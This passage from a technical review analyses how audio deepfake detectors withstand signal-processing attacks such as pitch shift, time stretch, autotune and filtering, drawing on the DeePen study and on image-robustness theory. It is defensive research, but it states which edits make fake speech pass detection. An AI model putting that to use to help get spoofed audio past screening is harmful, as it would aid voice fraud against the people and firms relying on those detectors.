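Müller and colleagues use 17 signal-processing attacks. Three add background music, background noise or Gaussian noise. Five change the balance of frequencies: equalisation, a high-pass filter, a low-pass filter, and two attacks that add or remove a little energy at random frequencies. Three alter the voice's pitch or speed: pitch shift, time stretch and autotune, which moves the pitch to the nearest note of a musical scale. The other six are echo, reverb, MP3 compression, a lower bit depth, a slow rise and fall in volume, and silence at the start of the clip.

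They took 200 genuine clips and 200 spoofs from ASVspoof 2019, and the same numbers from MLAAD, a newer collection that covers more than 55 speech synthesisers and over 25 languages. They applied every attack to every clip with random settings, and kept half of the results for testing. Each accuracy is therefore based on about 100 genuine clips and 100 spoofs.

None of the detectors withstood every attack. Five of the six openly available ones correctly classified fewer than 20% of the time-stretched genuine clips from ASVspoof 2019. The three commercial detectors, unnamed because of confidentiality agreements, had the same weakness. The table gives their accuracy on genuine clips and then on spoofs.

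| Attack (ASVspoof 2019 clips) | System I | System II | System III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 99% | 100% / 96% | 95% / 98% |
| Pitch shift | 16% / 85% | 32% / 98% | 10% / 99% |
| Time stretch | 14% / 84% | 25% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| Background noise | 97% / 86% | 100% / 86% | 96% / 83% |
| High-pass filter | 100% / 69% | 100% / 57% | 99% / 68% |

Pitch shift and time stretch lower the accuracy of Systems I and II, averaged over both classes, by 33 to 51 points. The paper's text gives the drop as 16 to 32 points, but 16% and 32% are the two systems' accuracies on pitch-shifted genuine clips.

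Pitch shift and time stretch mostly make genuine speech look fake, while the high-pass filter and background noise mostly make fake speech look genuine. A company that screens callers would therefore rank these attacks differently from a fraudster trying to get past the screening.

### How to read a cross-attack matrix

For the retraining experiments, Müller and colleagues used W2V2, a detector that feeds the output of wav2vec 2.0 (a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech) into a classifier based on AASIST. They trained it on ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD with no attacks, one attack, a subset of the 17 attacks, or all 17. They ran each version five times and report the average.

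In the cross-attack matrix of results, each row is a perturbation used in training and each column is an attack used in testing. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the detector trained without attacks. On the diagonal, the training and test attacks are the same. A negative number anywhere else may indicate a cross-attack trade-off, in which training against one attack reduces robustness to another.

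This is part of the matrix for ASVspoof 2019. The first row gives accuracies and the others give changes from it.

| Trained on | Background noise | Gaussian noise | High-pass | Pitch shift | Time stretch | Autotune | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 87.3% | 74.7% | 50.8% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| Background noise | +8.2 | +15.5 | +6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +3.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +7.8 | +21.6 | +8.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
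| High-pass filter | +1.9 | +6.0 | +36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Time stretch | +2.4 | +2.1 | +5.8 | +24.1 | +33.7 | −0.7 | +4.3 |
| All 17 | +9.6 | +21.4 | +34.9 | +25.2 | +33.0 | +28.9 | +12.9 |

Training on background noise raises accuracy under Gaussian noise from 74.7% to 90.2%. The mean includes unattacked clips as well as all 17 attacks, so it doesn't measure only robustness.

### Gains and losses on ASVspoof 2019

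Training on background noise looks almost harmless here. It improves accuracy more under Gaussian noise than under background noise, where accuracy was already higher. It lowers accuracy only under autotune, by 0.4 points. It doesn't protect the detector against pitch shift or time stretch, but it doesn't weaken it against them either.

The full matrix has 272 cells that test a classifier on a perturbation other than the one it was trained on. Accuracy falls in 72 of them, mostly by a point or two. The largest loss is 4.9 points, under autotune after training on background music, and no other loss exceeds 3.5. All 17 kinds of training raise mean accuracy. Accuracy on unattacked clips starts at 99.4% and never falls by more than 1.1 points.

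Training on time stretch protects against pitch shift, and vice versa, but training on anything else barely helps against either. Training on time stretch even helps slightly more against pitch shift (+24.1) than training on pitch shift does (+23.1). This may be because librosa, the audio library Müller and colleagues used, shifts pitch by stretching the clip and then resampling it, so both attacks leave similar traces. That is likelier than their suggestion that stretching a clip also changes its pitch, because the librosa function they used for stretching keeps the pitch constant.

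### The losses under autotune on MLAAD

The second matrix, for MLAAD, shows more losses. Accuracy falls in 136 of the 272 off-diagonal cells, and five of the 17 kinds of training lower mean accuracy, but no loss outside the autotune column exceeds 4.9 points. The table compares some of the changes under autotune on the two test sets.

| Trained on | ASVspoof 2019, autotune | MLAAD, autotune |
|---|---|---|
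| No attacks | 66.7% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise | −2.7 | −14.3 |
| Equalisation | −1.5 | −14.1 |
| Background music | −4.9 | −12.8 |
| Background noise | −0.4 | −7.8 |
| Silence at the start | +1.9 | −7.3 |
| High-pass filter | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Echo | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Autotune | +26.9 | +15.9 |

The 7.8-point drop under autotune is the only large loss from training on background noise in either matrix. But 14 of the 16 perturbations other than autotune each lowered accuracy under autotune when used for training, and the average change across the 16 was −8.4 points. Training on background noise did slightly less harm than average, and barely more than training on clips with silence added at the start. So the loss under autotune has little to do with background noise in particular. Training on Gaussian noise, equalisation or low-pass filtering lowered accuracy by about 5 to 6 points more than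 the average, which is better evidence that the choice of perturbation matters.

When autotune was also in the training data, the losses disappeared. Training on all 17 attacks raised accuracy on autotuned MLAAD clips by 18.9 points.

### Which losses are larger than chance?

*DeePen* gives no standard deviations, so a reader has to estimate the uncertainty. With 200 test clips and accuracies of 70–80%, two detectors' accuracies must differ by about 8 points to exceed sampling error, or perhaps by as little as 4 if both are tested on the same clips.

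If these accuracies varied between training runs as much as Alavi's error rates did, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Losses under 5 points could then easily be due to chance. Every loss on ASVspoof 2019 is under 5 points, and so is every loss on MLAAD outside the autotune column.

Even if training on one attack never affected results on any other, about seven of the 272 cells would show a loss beyond the usual 95% limits by chance. So an isolated loss of 4 or 5 points is weak evidence of a trade-off.

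The losses of 10 to 14 points under autotune are harder to attribute to chance. Every cell in a column uses the same baseline, so lucky baseline runs could make all the retrained detectors look worse. But single runs would probably have to vary by about 9 points or more to inflate the baseline by 8.4 points. Both matrices also appear to use the same detectors, since these trained on both collections. On ASVspoof 2019, their average change under autotune was only −0.2 points, so the baseline had no general advantage on autotuned speech.

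The kinds of training that did worst under autotune on MLAAD also tended to do worst on ASVspoof 2019. Across the 16 perturbations, the correlation between the two sets of changes is about 0.7. The test clips differ, so chance in choosing them can't explain this pattern, but chance variation between training runs could. Repeating the baseline, Gaussian-noise and silence training runs would help to test that explanation. Silence is a useful comparison because it should have little effect on how a detector handles pitch.

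The same caution applies to gains. All 16 other kinds of training raised accuracy under the high-pass filter on ASVspoof 2019, and training on silence raised it by 5.5 points. The original detector recognised only 2% of genuine clips after high-pass filtering, so almost any change to it was likely to raise that figure.

### Which class loses

*DeePen* also reports results for each class, but only on ASVspoof 2019. In those results, the losses under autotune are entirely on genuine speech. After training on background music, for instance, accuracy on autotuned genuine clips falls from 33.4% to 23.6%, while the classifier still labels every autotuned spoof correctly.

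The spoofs show a more serious loss, which is hidden inside some of the largest gains.

| Training | Attack | Genuine, before and after | Spoof, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Gaussian noise | 51.4% → 98.0% | 98.0% → 82.4% |
| Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise | 51.4% → 96.2% | 98.0% → 96.4% |
| High-pass filter | High-pass filter | 2.0% → 96.6% | 99.6% → 77.6% |
| Pitch shift | Pitch shift | 11.0% → 92.6% | 99.0% → 63.6% |
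| All 17 | Pitch shift | 11.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 65.2% |

Training on background noise raised average accuracy under Gaussian noise by 15.5 points, but it also raised the share of noisy spoofs that the detector accepts from 2.0% to 17.6%. With about 100 spoofs, that increase is well beyond sampling error, though the variation between runs is unknown. Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on genuine speech by nearly as much and lowered accuracy on spoofs by only 1.6 points.

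This change helps an attacker who wants a fake accepted most when training includes all 17 attacks. After that retraining, the detector's lowest accuracy on spoofs under any attack fell from 92.2% to 65.2%, with the new low occurring under pitch shift. Its lowest accuracy on genuine clips rose from 2.0% to 91.8%. Someone checking recordings from real witnesses would almost certainly prefer the retrained detector, though the original might suit fraud detection better.

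However, the original detector labelled nearly every pitch-shifted clip a spoof, so it got the spoofs right without distinguishing them from genuine speech. The retrained detector does distinguish them, though imperfectly. *DeePen* doesn't report EERs or the detectors' scores, so we can't know how much of the loss on spoofs a stricter threshold would recover.

### One round of the loop

The ASVspoof matrix contains enough information to work through one round of attacking and retraining:

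1. **Find the worst attack.** The detector trained without attacks does worst under the high-pass filter, at 50.8%. Time stretch is almost as bad at 51.5%, and pitch shift is next at 55.0%.
2. **Retrain on it.** Training on the high-pass filter raises accuracy under that filter to 87.1%.
3. **Test every attack again.** Time stretch is now the worst, still at 51.5%.

Worst-attack accuracy has risen by only 0.7 points, although accuracy under the chosen attack has risen by 36.3 and the mean by 3.5. The round of training removed one of three about equally serious weaknesses, so worst-attack accuracy can't rise much until the other two are also removed. The round hasn't harmed the detector under time stretch.

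The choice of attack also depends on averaging the two classes, because all the serious errors in step 1 are on genuine speech. If the trainer had looked only at spoofs, the low-pass filter would have been the worst attack, with 92.2% caught, and there would have been little reason to train on the high-pass filter. Under the high-pass filter, the detector caught 99.6% of spoofs before the round and 77.6% after it.

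The next round would add time stretch, but the matrix doesn't show the results of that round, because its row for time stretch describes a detector trained on time stretch alone, not one already trained on the high-pass filter. Gains from separate perturbations don't generally add up, though if they did here, echo would be the next worst attack, at about 66%. For example, the nine perturbations in the subset described below raise accuracy under Gaussian noise by a total of 75.6 points when used separately, which would take it from 74.7% to over 150%, but by only 22.2 points when used together.

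### Training on nine perturbations instead of seventeen

Müller and colleagues use the matrix to choose a smaller training set. For each column, they select the training perturbation with the largest gain, if that gain is at least 5 points. They leave out any perturbation that is never selected.

On ASVspoof 2019, training on any one of nine perturbations helps most against that same perturbation. The nine are background music, background noise, Gaussian noise, amplitude modulation (a rise and fall in volume), autotune, echo, high-pass filtering, MP3 compression and time stretch. Training on time stretch also helps most against pitch shift. Against the other seven perturbations, no training raises accuracy by 5 points, in most cases because accuracy was already above 94%.

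| | All 17 | Selected nine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain, ASVspoof 2019 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Worst-attack accuracy, ASVspoof 2019 | 80.2% (pitch shift) | 78.9% (pitch shift) |
| Mean gain, MLAAD | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Worst-attack accuracy, MLAAD | 78.9% (Gaussian noise) | 79.3% (Gaussian noise) |

The smaller set does almost as well, which suggests that much of the protection transfers between perturbations. The main exception is the low-pass filter. Training on it improved performance under the same filter by 4.8 points, just below the cutoff for including it in the smaller set. On MLAAD, training on the smaller set raised accuracy under the low-pass filter by only 2.7 points, compared with 11.1 for training on all 17 perturbations.

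The two detectors also make different kinds of error on ASVspoof 2019, despite their similar worst-attack accuracies. Under pitch shift, the detector trained on all 17 correctly classifies 95.2% of genuine clips and 65.2% of spoofs. For the detector trained on the selected nine, the published averages imply 76.8% and 81.0%. It therefore accepts about half as many spoofs as the first detector but rejects almost five times as many genuine clips.

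The rule selected the nine perturbations using results on the same ASVspoof 2019 test clips used to evaluate them, so the comparison on that dataset slightly favours them. The nine also hold up fairly well on MLAAD, which is a partial check. But applying the rule to the MLAAD matrix would select 11 perturbations, dropping background noise and adding the low-pass filter and the two attacks that add or remove energy at random frequencies. The best subset therefore depends on the recordings as well as the attacks.

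The rule also ignores losses, since it uses only the largest gain in each column. A perturbation that gained 6 points against one attack and lost 15 against another could still be selected.

### Other evidence from speech detectors

Another way to look for harm is to leave one of several perturbations out of training. Average accuracy should rise if training on that perturbation had weakened the detector elsewhere by more than it helped. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports such a test for a detection system trained against an agent that learns how much weight to give each perturbation. Average accuracy under attack was 0.74 with the full set. It fell to 0.68 without EnCodec, a neural codec; 0.70 without pitch shift; 0.71 without Opus, a codec common in internet calls; and 0.73 without time stretch.

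So none of these perturbations did more harm than good on average. Removing time stretch may have had little effect because pitch shift, which stayed in training, covered most of the same weakness. But a perturbation could still have weakened the classifier against one particular attack, since a larger gain elsewhere would hide that loss in the average.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the detector Wav2Vec2BERT on pitch shift, time stretch, and Opus and EnCodec compression. The largest gains were under compression. Accuracy under noise, already high, also became less variable, although added noise was not one of the four perturbations. *End-to-end Audio Deepfake Detection from RAW Waveforms* (2025) reports gains in every test setting, including on fakes from neural codecs, after training on pitch shift, time stretch and Gaussian noise together. Both results suggest that robustness can transfer,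 but neither study isolates the effect of a single perturbation.

A comparison in *DeePen* suggests the same. The public version of W2V2 was trained with RawBoost, which augments training audio with several kinds of noise and filtering. It averaged 96% on autotuned ASVspoof clips and 91.5% on high-pass-filtered ones, compared with 66.7% and 50.8% for the version that Müller and colleagues trained without attacks. The two versions did about equally badly under pitch shift and time stretch. The public version was also trained only on ASVspoof 2019, so RawBoost may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison shows no sign that training on noise must weaken a detector against autotune.

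### A sound-event study without a cross-noise test

Noise is also a natural attack on home-security devices that detect breaking glass or gunshots. In *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021) trained separate classifiers for several such sounds. The strongest white noise cut the gunshot classifier's accuracy from 99% to 50%, and background noise cut the glass-break classifier's from 99% to 71%. After training on the same type of noise, both classifiers scored at least 99.7% in these tests.

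Dos Santos and Nilizadeh didn't test the classifiers trained on white noise against background noise, or the reverse, so their study provides no evidence about trade-offs between the two. They also added noise only to gunshots and breaking glass, in both training and testing, so a classifier could do well by treating noise as a sign of a gunshot. This shortcut may explain the near-perfect results. The classifiers trained on background noise reached 100% accuracy, higher than their accuracy on clean audio before the training. Testing them on noisy recordings of music or children playing would show whether they had learned the shortcut.

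### Noise training and optimised attacks

Experiments on speech recognisers directly test whether ordinary noise helps against optimised attacks, although recognisers turn speech into text and so aren't classifiers in the usual sense. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained three versions of each of four recognisers on 100 hours of audiobook recordings: one without augmentation, one with small speed changes, and one with speed changes, background noise and reverb. They then ran a white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on every version, computing 300 perturbations for each to make it output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

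The table gives the attack's success rate and the perturbation's SNR, averaged over short frames of the clip. A lower SNR means the attacker had to add more noise.

| Recogniser | No augmentation | Speed | Speed, noise and reverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 88.3%, 9.3 dB | 86.0%, 9.5 dB | 74.0%, 6.7 dB |
| Seq2seq 2 | 98.3%, 19.4 dB | 99.6%, 18.8 dB | 96.0%, 15.9 dB |
| wav2vec | 100%, 18.5 dB | 99.6%, 14.1 dB | 100%, 18.3 dB |
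| Transformer | 100%, 28.9 dB | 100%, 27.2 dB | 100%, 27.6 dB |

Noise and reverb clearly helped the first recogniser, lowering the attack's success rate by 14.3 points. For the second, the success rate fell so little that it could be chance, but the attack needed noticeably more noise. The other two gained little, and the attack still succeeded every time. Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves robustness "across the board", but these results support only the weaker claim that it helped some recognisers and did no serious harm to the rest.

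The wav2vec results show one possible trade-off. Training with speed changes alone forced the attacker to add 4.5 dB more noise and raised the number of steps before the attack first succeeded from 155 to 343. When training also included noise and reverb, both figures fell almost to their original levels. The training noise may have cancelled the benefit of the speed changes, but there was apparently only one model per setting, so the difference could also be variation between training runs.

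### Training on optimised attacks and recognising birds

Classifiers can also be trained on optimised attacks and tested on ordinary changes in the recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two bird-sound classifiers, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, mostly on recordings aimed at a single bird. They then tested both on seven sets of continuous outdoor recordings with other species, wind and different microphones. The score, class mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't.

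The study compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training. In one, the attack raises the classification loss. In the other, it changes the network's internal representation of the clip as much as possible. Training against the first attack raised the average clean score from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. Ordinary training already included background noise, coloured noise and changes of volume, so these gains came on top of the usual augmentation.

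Scores fell slightly on a few test sets. ConvNeXt's score on recordings from Hawaii fell from 0.24 to 0.23 with either kind of adversarial training. Its score on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada fell from 0.46 to 0.43 after training against attacks on the internal representation. The paper's text mentions the Hawaii loss but not the Sierra Nevada one.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the attacked clips. The adversarial training also perturbed the network's weights, which can improve generalisation by itself. On the validation recordings, attacks a hundredth as large as the ones finally chosen produced about two thirds of the improvement. A training run with perturbed weights and no attacked clips would separate the two effects, but Heinrich and colleagues don't report one.

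Robustness also transferred between the two attacks. Under a medium-strength attack on its internal representation, AudioProtoPNet kept about 20% of its clean score after ordinary training, 29% after training on that type of attack, and 63% after training on attacks that raise the loss. These percentages are converted from the robustness score that Heinrich and colleagues report. Training on the attack that was stronger in testing therefore gave better protection, even against the other attack.

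Neither kind of training gave much protection against the stronger attack. At the same medium strength, half the size used in training, attacks that raise the loss left every classifier with less than a fifth of its clean score. These attacks used ten steps of PGD, while training had used single-step attacks.

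## Why would robustness to one perturbation cost robustness to another?

Two perturbations may really conflict, meaning that no single classifier can withstand both as well as two classifiers that each specialise in one. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial task and measured a similar loss of robustness on images. Robustness can also drop for simpler reasons, such as a shifted threshold or forgetting. For ordinary audio processing, the evidence is mostly against a real conflict, because a detector can learn to handle noise and autotune together. The losses under autotune may instead come from the detector relying on different cues, or partly from chance.

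### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh's task has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature averages $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. If there are $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and the constant $\alpha$ is 2, then $\eta$ is only 0.02. One weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

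One attacker has an L-infinity limit of $2\eta$, here 0.04, and can shift every weak feature but barely touch the strong one. The other has an L1 limit of 2, just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but far too little to matter if spread over the weak ones. With $p_0$ at 95%, the two obvious classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
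|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| The weak features | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine the features. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, which is no better than guessing. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an example of class +1. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature down by $2\eta$. The strong feature still points to class +1, but the weak ones now look exactly like those of class −1.
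2. Take an example of class −1. The L1 attacker flips the strong feature, which now points to class +1. The weak features still look like class −1.
3. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Whenever it answers +1, it is right about the first and wrong about the second.
4. The same argument works with the classes swapped. The accuracies under these two perturbations therefore add up to exactly 100%, and stronger perturbations within the limits can only lower the total.

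The proof doesn't mention the classifier's size or the amount of training data, so increasing either can't help.

But the task is much simpler than real speech. One of the two attackers fully controls each feature, and the proof would fail if there were also features that neither could flip. Real speech may well have such features. An attacked example in the task also shows no sign of which attack was used, whereas autotune or a codec may leave recognisable traces.

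The result also depends on the limits. Tramèr and Boneh show that with an L-infinity limit of $1.5\eta$ and an L1 limit of 3, a non-linear classifier can get at least 65% of examples right under both attacks. It uses only the sign of the strong feature, so changing that feature's size without changing its sign doesn't help the attacker. However, an attacker who combines the attacks, using two thirds of the first limit and one third of the second, can set the strong feature and the average of every weak feature to zero, which leaves no information about the class. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a study of image classifiers, likewise recommends testing many perturbation sizes before deciding whether robustness transfers.

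A second theorem replaces the L1 attack with small rotations and shifts of an image, which hide the strong feature among the weak ones. With at least 200 weak features and 49 positions for the strong one, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. Pitch shift similarly moves a voice's harmonics to different rows of a spectrogram, so training on noise might weaken a detector against pitch shift. It made no difference in *DeePen*, but the detector had little robustness to pitch shift to lose.

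### What the conflict costs on images

Tramèr and Boneh compared specialists, each trained on one attack, with two networks trained on several attacks, one with the "max" strategy and one with "avg". The table shows the better of these two joint networks. If it matched every specialist, its union accuracy could be as high as the worst specialist's accuracy.

| Images and attacks | Worst specialist | Joint network, union | Gap |
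|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: L-infinity, L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR10: L-infinity, rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 |
| MNIST: L-infinity, rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 7.6 |
| MNIST: L-infinity, L1, L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 19.4 |

Some of each gap could arise without any conflict, because the attacks may succeed on different images. This explains little of the gaps on CIFAR10 with L-infinity and L1 attacks, where the joint network was 5.3 points behind the specialist under the L-infinity attack and 3.7 points under the L1 attack.

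These losses in robustness are relative to networks trained on a single attack. Training on one attack can still help greatly against another. An ordinary CIFAR10 network scored 0% under either L1 or L-infinity attacks, while one trained only on L1 attacks scored 53.4% under L-infinity attacks.

Mixing the attacks at reduced strength sometimes lowered accuracy more than either attack alone. When an attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity perturbation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L-infinity and L1 perturbations on CIFAR10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

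At least one of the losses in robustness was avoidable. Rotating a CIFAR10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could check for them and pass the image to the right specialist network. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would match the specialists' mean accuracy of about 77%. Joint training did not find this solution, and its best network reached 73%.

The largest gap, on MNIST, comes partly from gradient masking. The network trained on L-infinity attacks had learned to largely ignore pixel values below 0.3, the attack's limit. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or white, so an L-infinity attack can't push a black pixel past that threshold. An L2 attack can, by concentrating on a few pixels, but PGD has no gradient to follow below the threshold. This network scored 78.1% under an L2 version of PGD and 14.0% under an attack that used only the network's decisions.

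The joint networks learned the same thresholds, which kept their training loss low without making them robust to L1 and L2 attacks. A speech detector could do something similar by ignoring every spectrogram cell quieter than the training noise.

### The same comparison in audio

*DeePen* lets readers compare specialists with a joint detector in audio. On ASVspoof 2019, the detector trained on all 17 attacks beat the specialist under 11 of them and was never more than 1.4 points behind. On MLAAD, it trailed the specialist under only three attacks: high-pass filtering (by 4.4 points), Gaussian noise (3.2) and MP3 compression (0.3). Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

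A substantial conflict between any of these perturbations would have made the joint detector clearly worse than the specialists. However, the joint detector trained on more attacked clips than the specialists did, which may have made up for a small conflict. The attack settings were also random, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's attackers searched for a damaging perturbation of each image, so optimised audio attacks could still conflict.

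More often, robustness to one perturbation doesn't transfer to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that treat a program file as an image. Some had trained on PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, and others on MalGuise, an attack that changes a few parts of the file and preserves its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent robustness to MalGuise. Raising the limit on PGD's changes during training didn't reliably help either. In audio, robustness also seems not to transfer between noise and pitch shift.

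### Does noise training change which frequencies matter?

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different explanation for trade-offs. In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes. It should do better against noise and blur, and worse against fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter the low frequencies.

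The accuracies on CIFAR10 mostly fit this. The last column is for a network that received only low-pass-filtered images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
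| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The low-pass filter is good evidence for the explanation because it removes fine detail without adding noise in training, and it produces the same pattern of gains and losses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

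Yin and colleagues also measured the networks' error rates after adding a faint wave pattern of one frequency at a time, always with the same L2 norm. Noise training and adversarial training made CIFAR10 networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

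The explanation fails in one case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images have so much of their content at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes low-frequency robustness as less straightforward, and notes that making a network ignore high frequencies considerably reduces its clean accuracy.

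Applying this to audio is a hypothesis, and "frequency" can mean two things for a spectrogram. It can mean how finely the spectrogram varies, as in an image, or the frequency of the sound, which is one of the spectrogram's axes. The second meaning is simpler to test. Most of the energy in speech is at low sound frequencies, so white noise masks the high ones first. A detector trained with white noise should therefore rely more on low frequencies and be more vulnerable to changes in them.

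This assumes that the detector already relied on high frequencies. The RawNet3 detector that F-SAT hardened did, and *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* describes this reliance as common among the best detectors. *SONAR* (2025), however, claims that detectors overfit to low-frequency patterns and ignore higher-frequency artefacts.

The two claims may hold for different detectors. The location of the artefacts also matters. *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* (2024) places the artefacts of current fake speech mostly at high frequencies, which codecs or resampling may remove. A detector trained on clips altered in this way might already rely little on high frequencies, so noise training would have little effect on that reliance.

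An experiment could test the hypothesis as follows:

1. Train one version of a detector without noise, one on white noise, one on noise confined below 4 kHz and one on noise confined above 4 kHz. Use the same SNR for all the noise and repeat each training run several times.
2. Add a narrow band of noise with a fixed norm to the test clips, one band at a time. The resulting error rates show how much each detector depends on each band.
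3. Test every detector under autotune and under mild high-pass and low-pass filters.

If the hypothesis is right, training on high-frequency noise should make the detector depend more on the low bands and do worse under the high-pass filter, and training on low-frequency noise should have the opposite effect. The filters need to be mild, because a strong one can lower accuracy so far that training can't reduce it further. In *DeePen*, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under the high-pass filter, contrary to the prediction, but accuracy on genuine speech was already so low under that filter that it could barely fall further.

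### Losses that only look like a conflict

A classifier whose **clean accuracy** has dropped will do worse under most attacks, as Kawa's hardened detector did. To check whether the two kinds of robustness also conflict, a tester can compare the old and new classifiers only on clips that both get right without an attack. In the image table, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and accuracy in fog by 17, so the drop in clean accuracy could explain about half of the loss in fog. Noise training lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and accuracy in fog by 18, so most of that loss needs another explanation.

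If training raises all of a detector's scores by the same amount, the detector accepts more genuine clips and more spoofs under every attack. Accuracy at the old threshold then rises for genuine clips and falls for spoofs, but the EER under each attack stays the same.

A small network may lack the capacity to learn to resist two attacks. It should then have trouble even with attacked clips from its own training data, and a larger network should do better. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks had 100% accuracy on their CIFAR10 training images, so capacity wasn't the problem there. They suggest that the networks memorised images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. Training on more images would help to check this, because the gap should close if the networks lacked data and remain if the conflict is real. In audio, if capacity is the problem, trade-offs should be larger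 for a small network such as LCNN than for W2V2, whose speech model alone has 300 million parameters.

**Overfitting to one attack.** A classifier can learn the details of its training perturbation instead of a general defence. Tramèr and Boneh saw this when their L1 attack changed the same share of pixels in every step. The network became robust to that version of the attack but not to L1 attacks in general. Varying the share at random fixed the problem. To check for this in audio, a tester can use new noise recordings and different noise levels. An overfitted classifier will do much worse on these than on the training noise, even though the type of perturbation is the same.

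Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo what the classifier learned about an old one. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with a CIFAR10 network that was already robust to L-infinity attacks. They fine-tuned it on one attack after another, for three epochs each, and measured its accuracy under the other attacks before and after. Their 21 attacks included L1 and L2 attacks and visible changes such as fog, snow and blur. Training on L-infinity, L2 or L1 attacks helped against most of the visible changes, but training on most of the visible changes reduced robustness to L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks.

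Tramèr and Boneh's theorem doesn't predict this asymmetry, because in their task a gain against either attack means a loss against the other. Forgetting may explain it, since the network started out robust to L-infinity attacks and later training could undo that. Training on the Pixel attack even lowered robustness to Pixel itself, which a conflict between different attacks can't explain.

Wang and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far fine-tuning on a new attack can move the weights before the average loss under the old and new attacks rises:

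$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \psi < 90^\circ$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between the gradient of $R_{\text{avg}}$ and the gradient for the new attack, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the gradient has norm 1 and the curvature is 10, the limit is 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees and about 0.02 at 84 degrees.

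A step within the limit can still make the classifier worse against the old attack if it gains more against the new one. The angle between the two attacks' own gradients is therefore more informative. If the angle is below 90 degrees and robustness to the old attack still falls, the steps were probably too large. If it is above 90 degrees, small steps that help against the new attack hurt against the old one, but this is only true at the current weights, and other weights might work for both. The clearest test for forgetting is to train on both attacks together from the start, because that would remove forgetting but not a real conflict.

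### Noise and autotune

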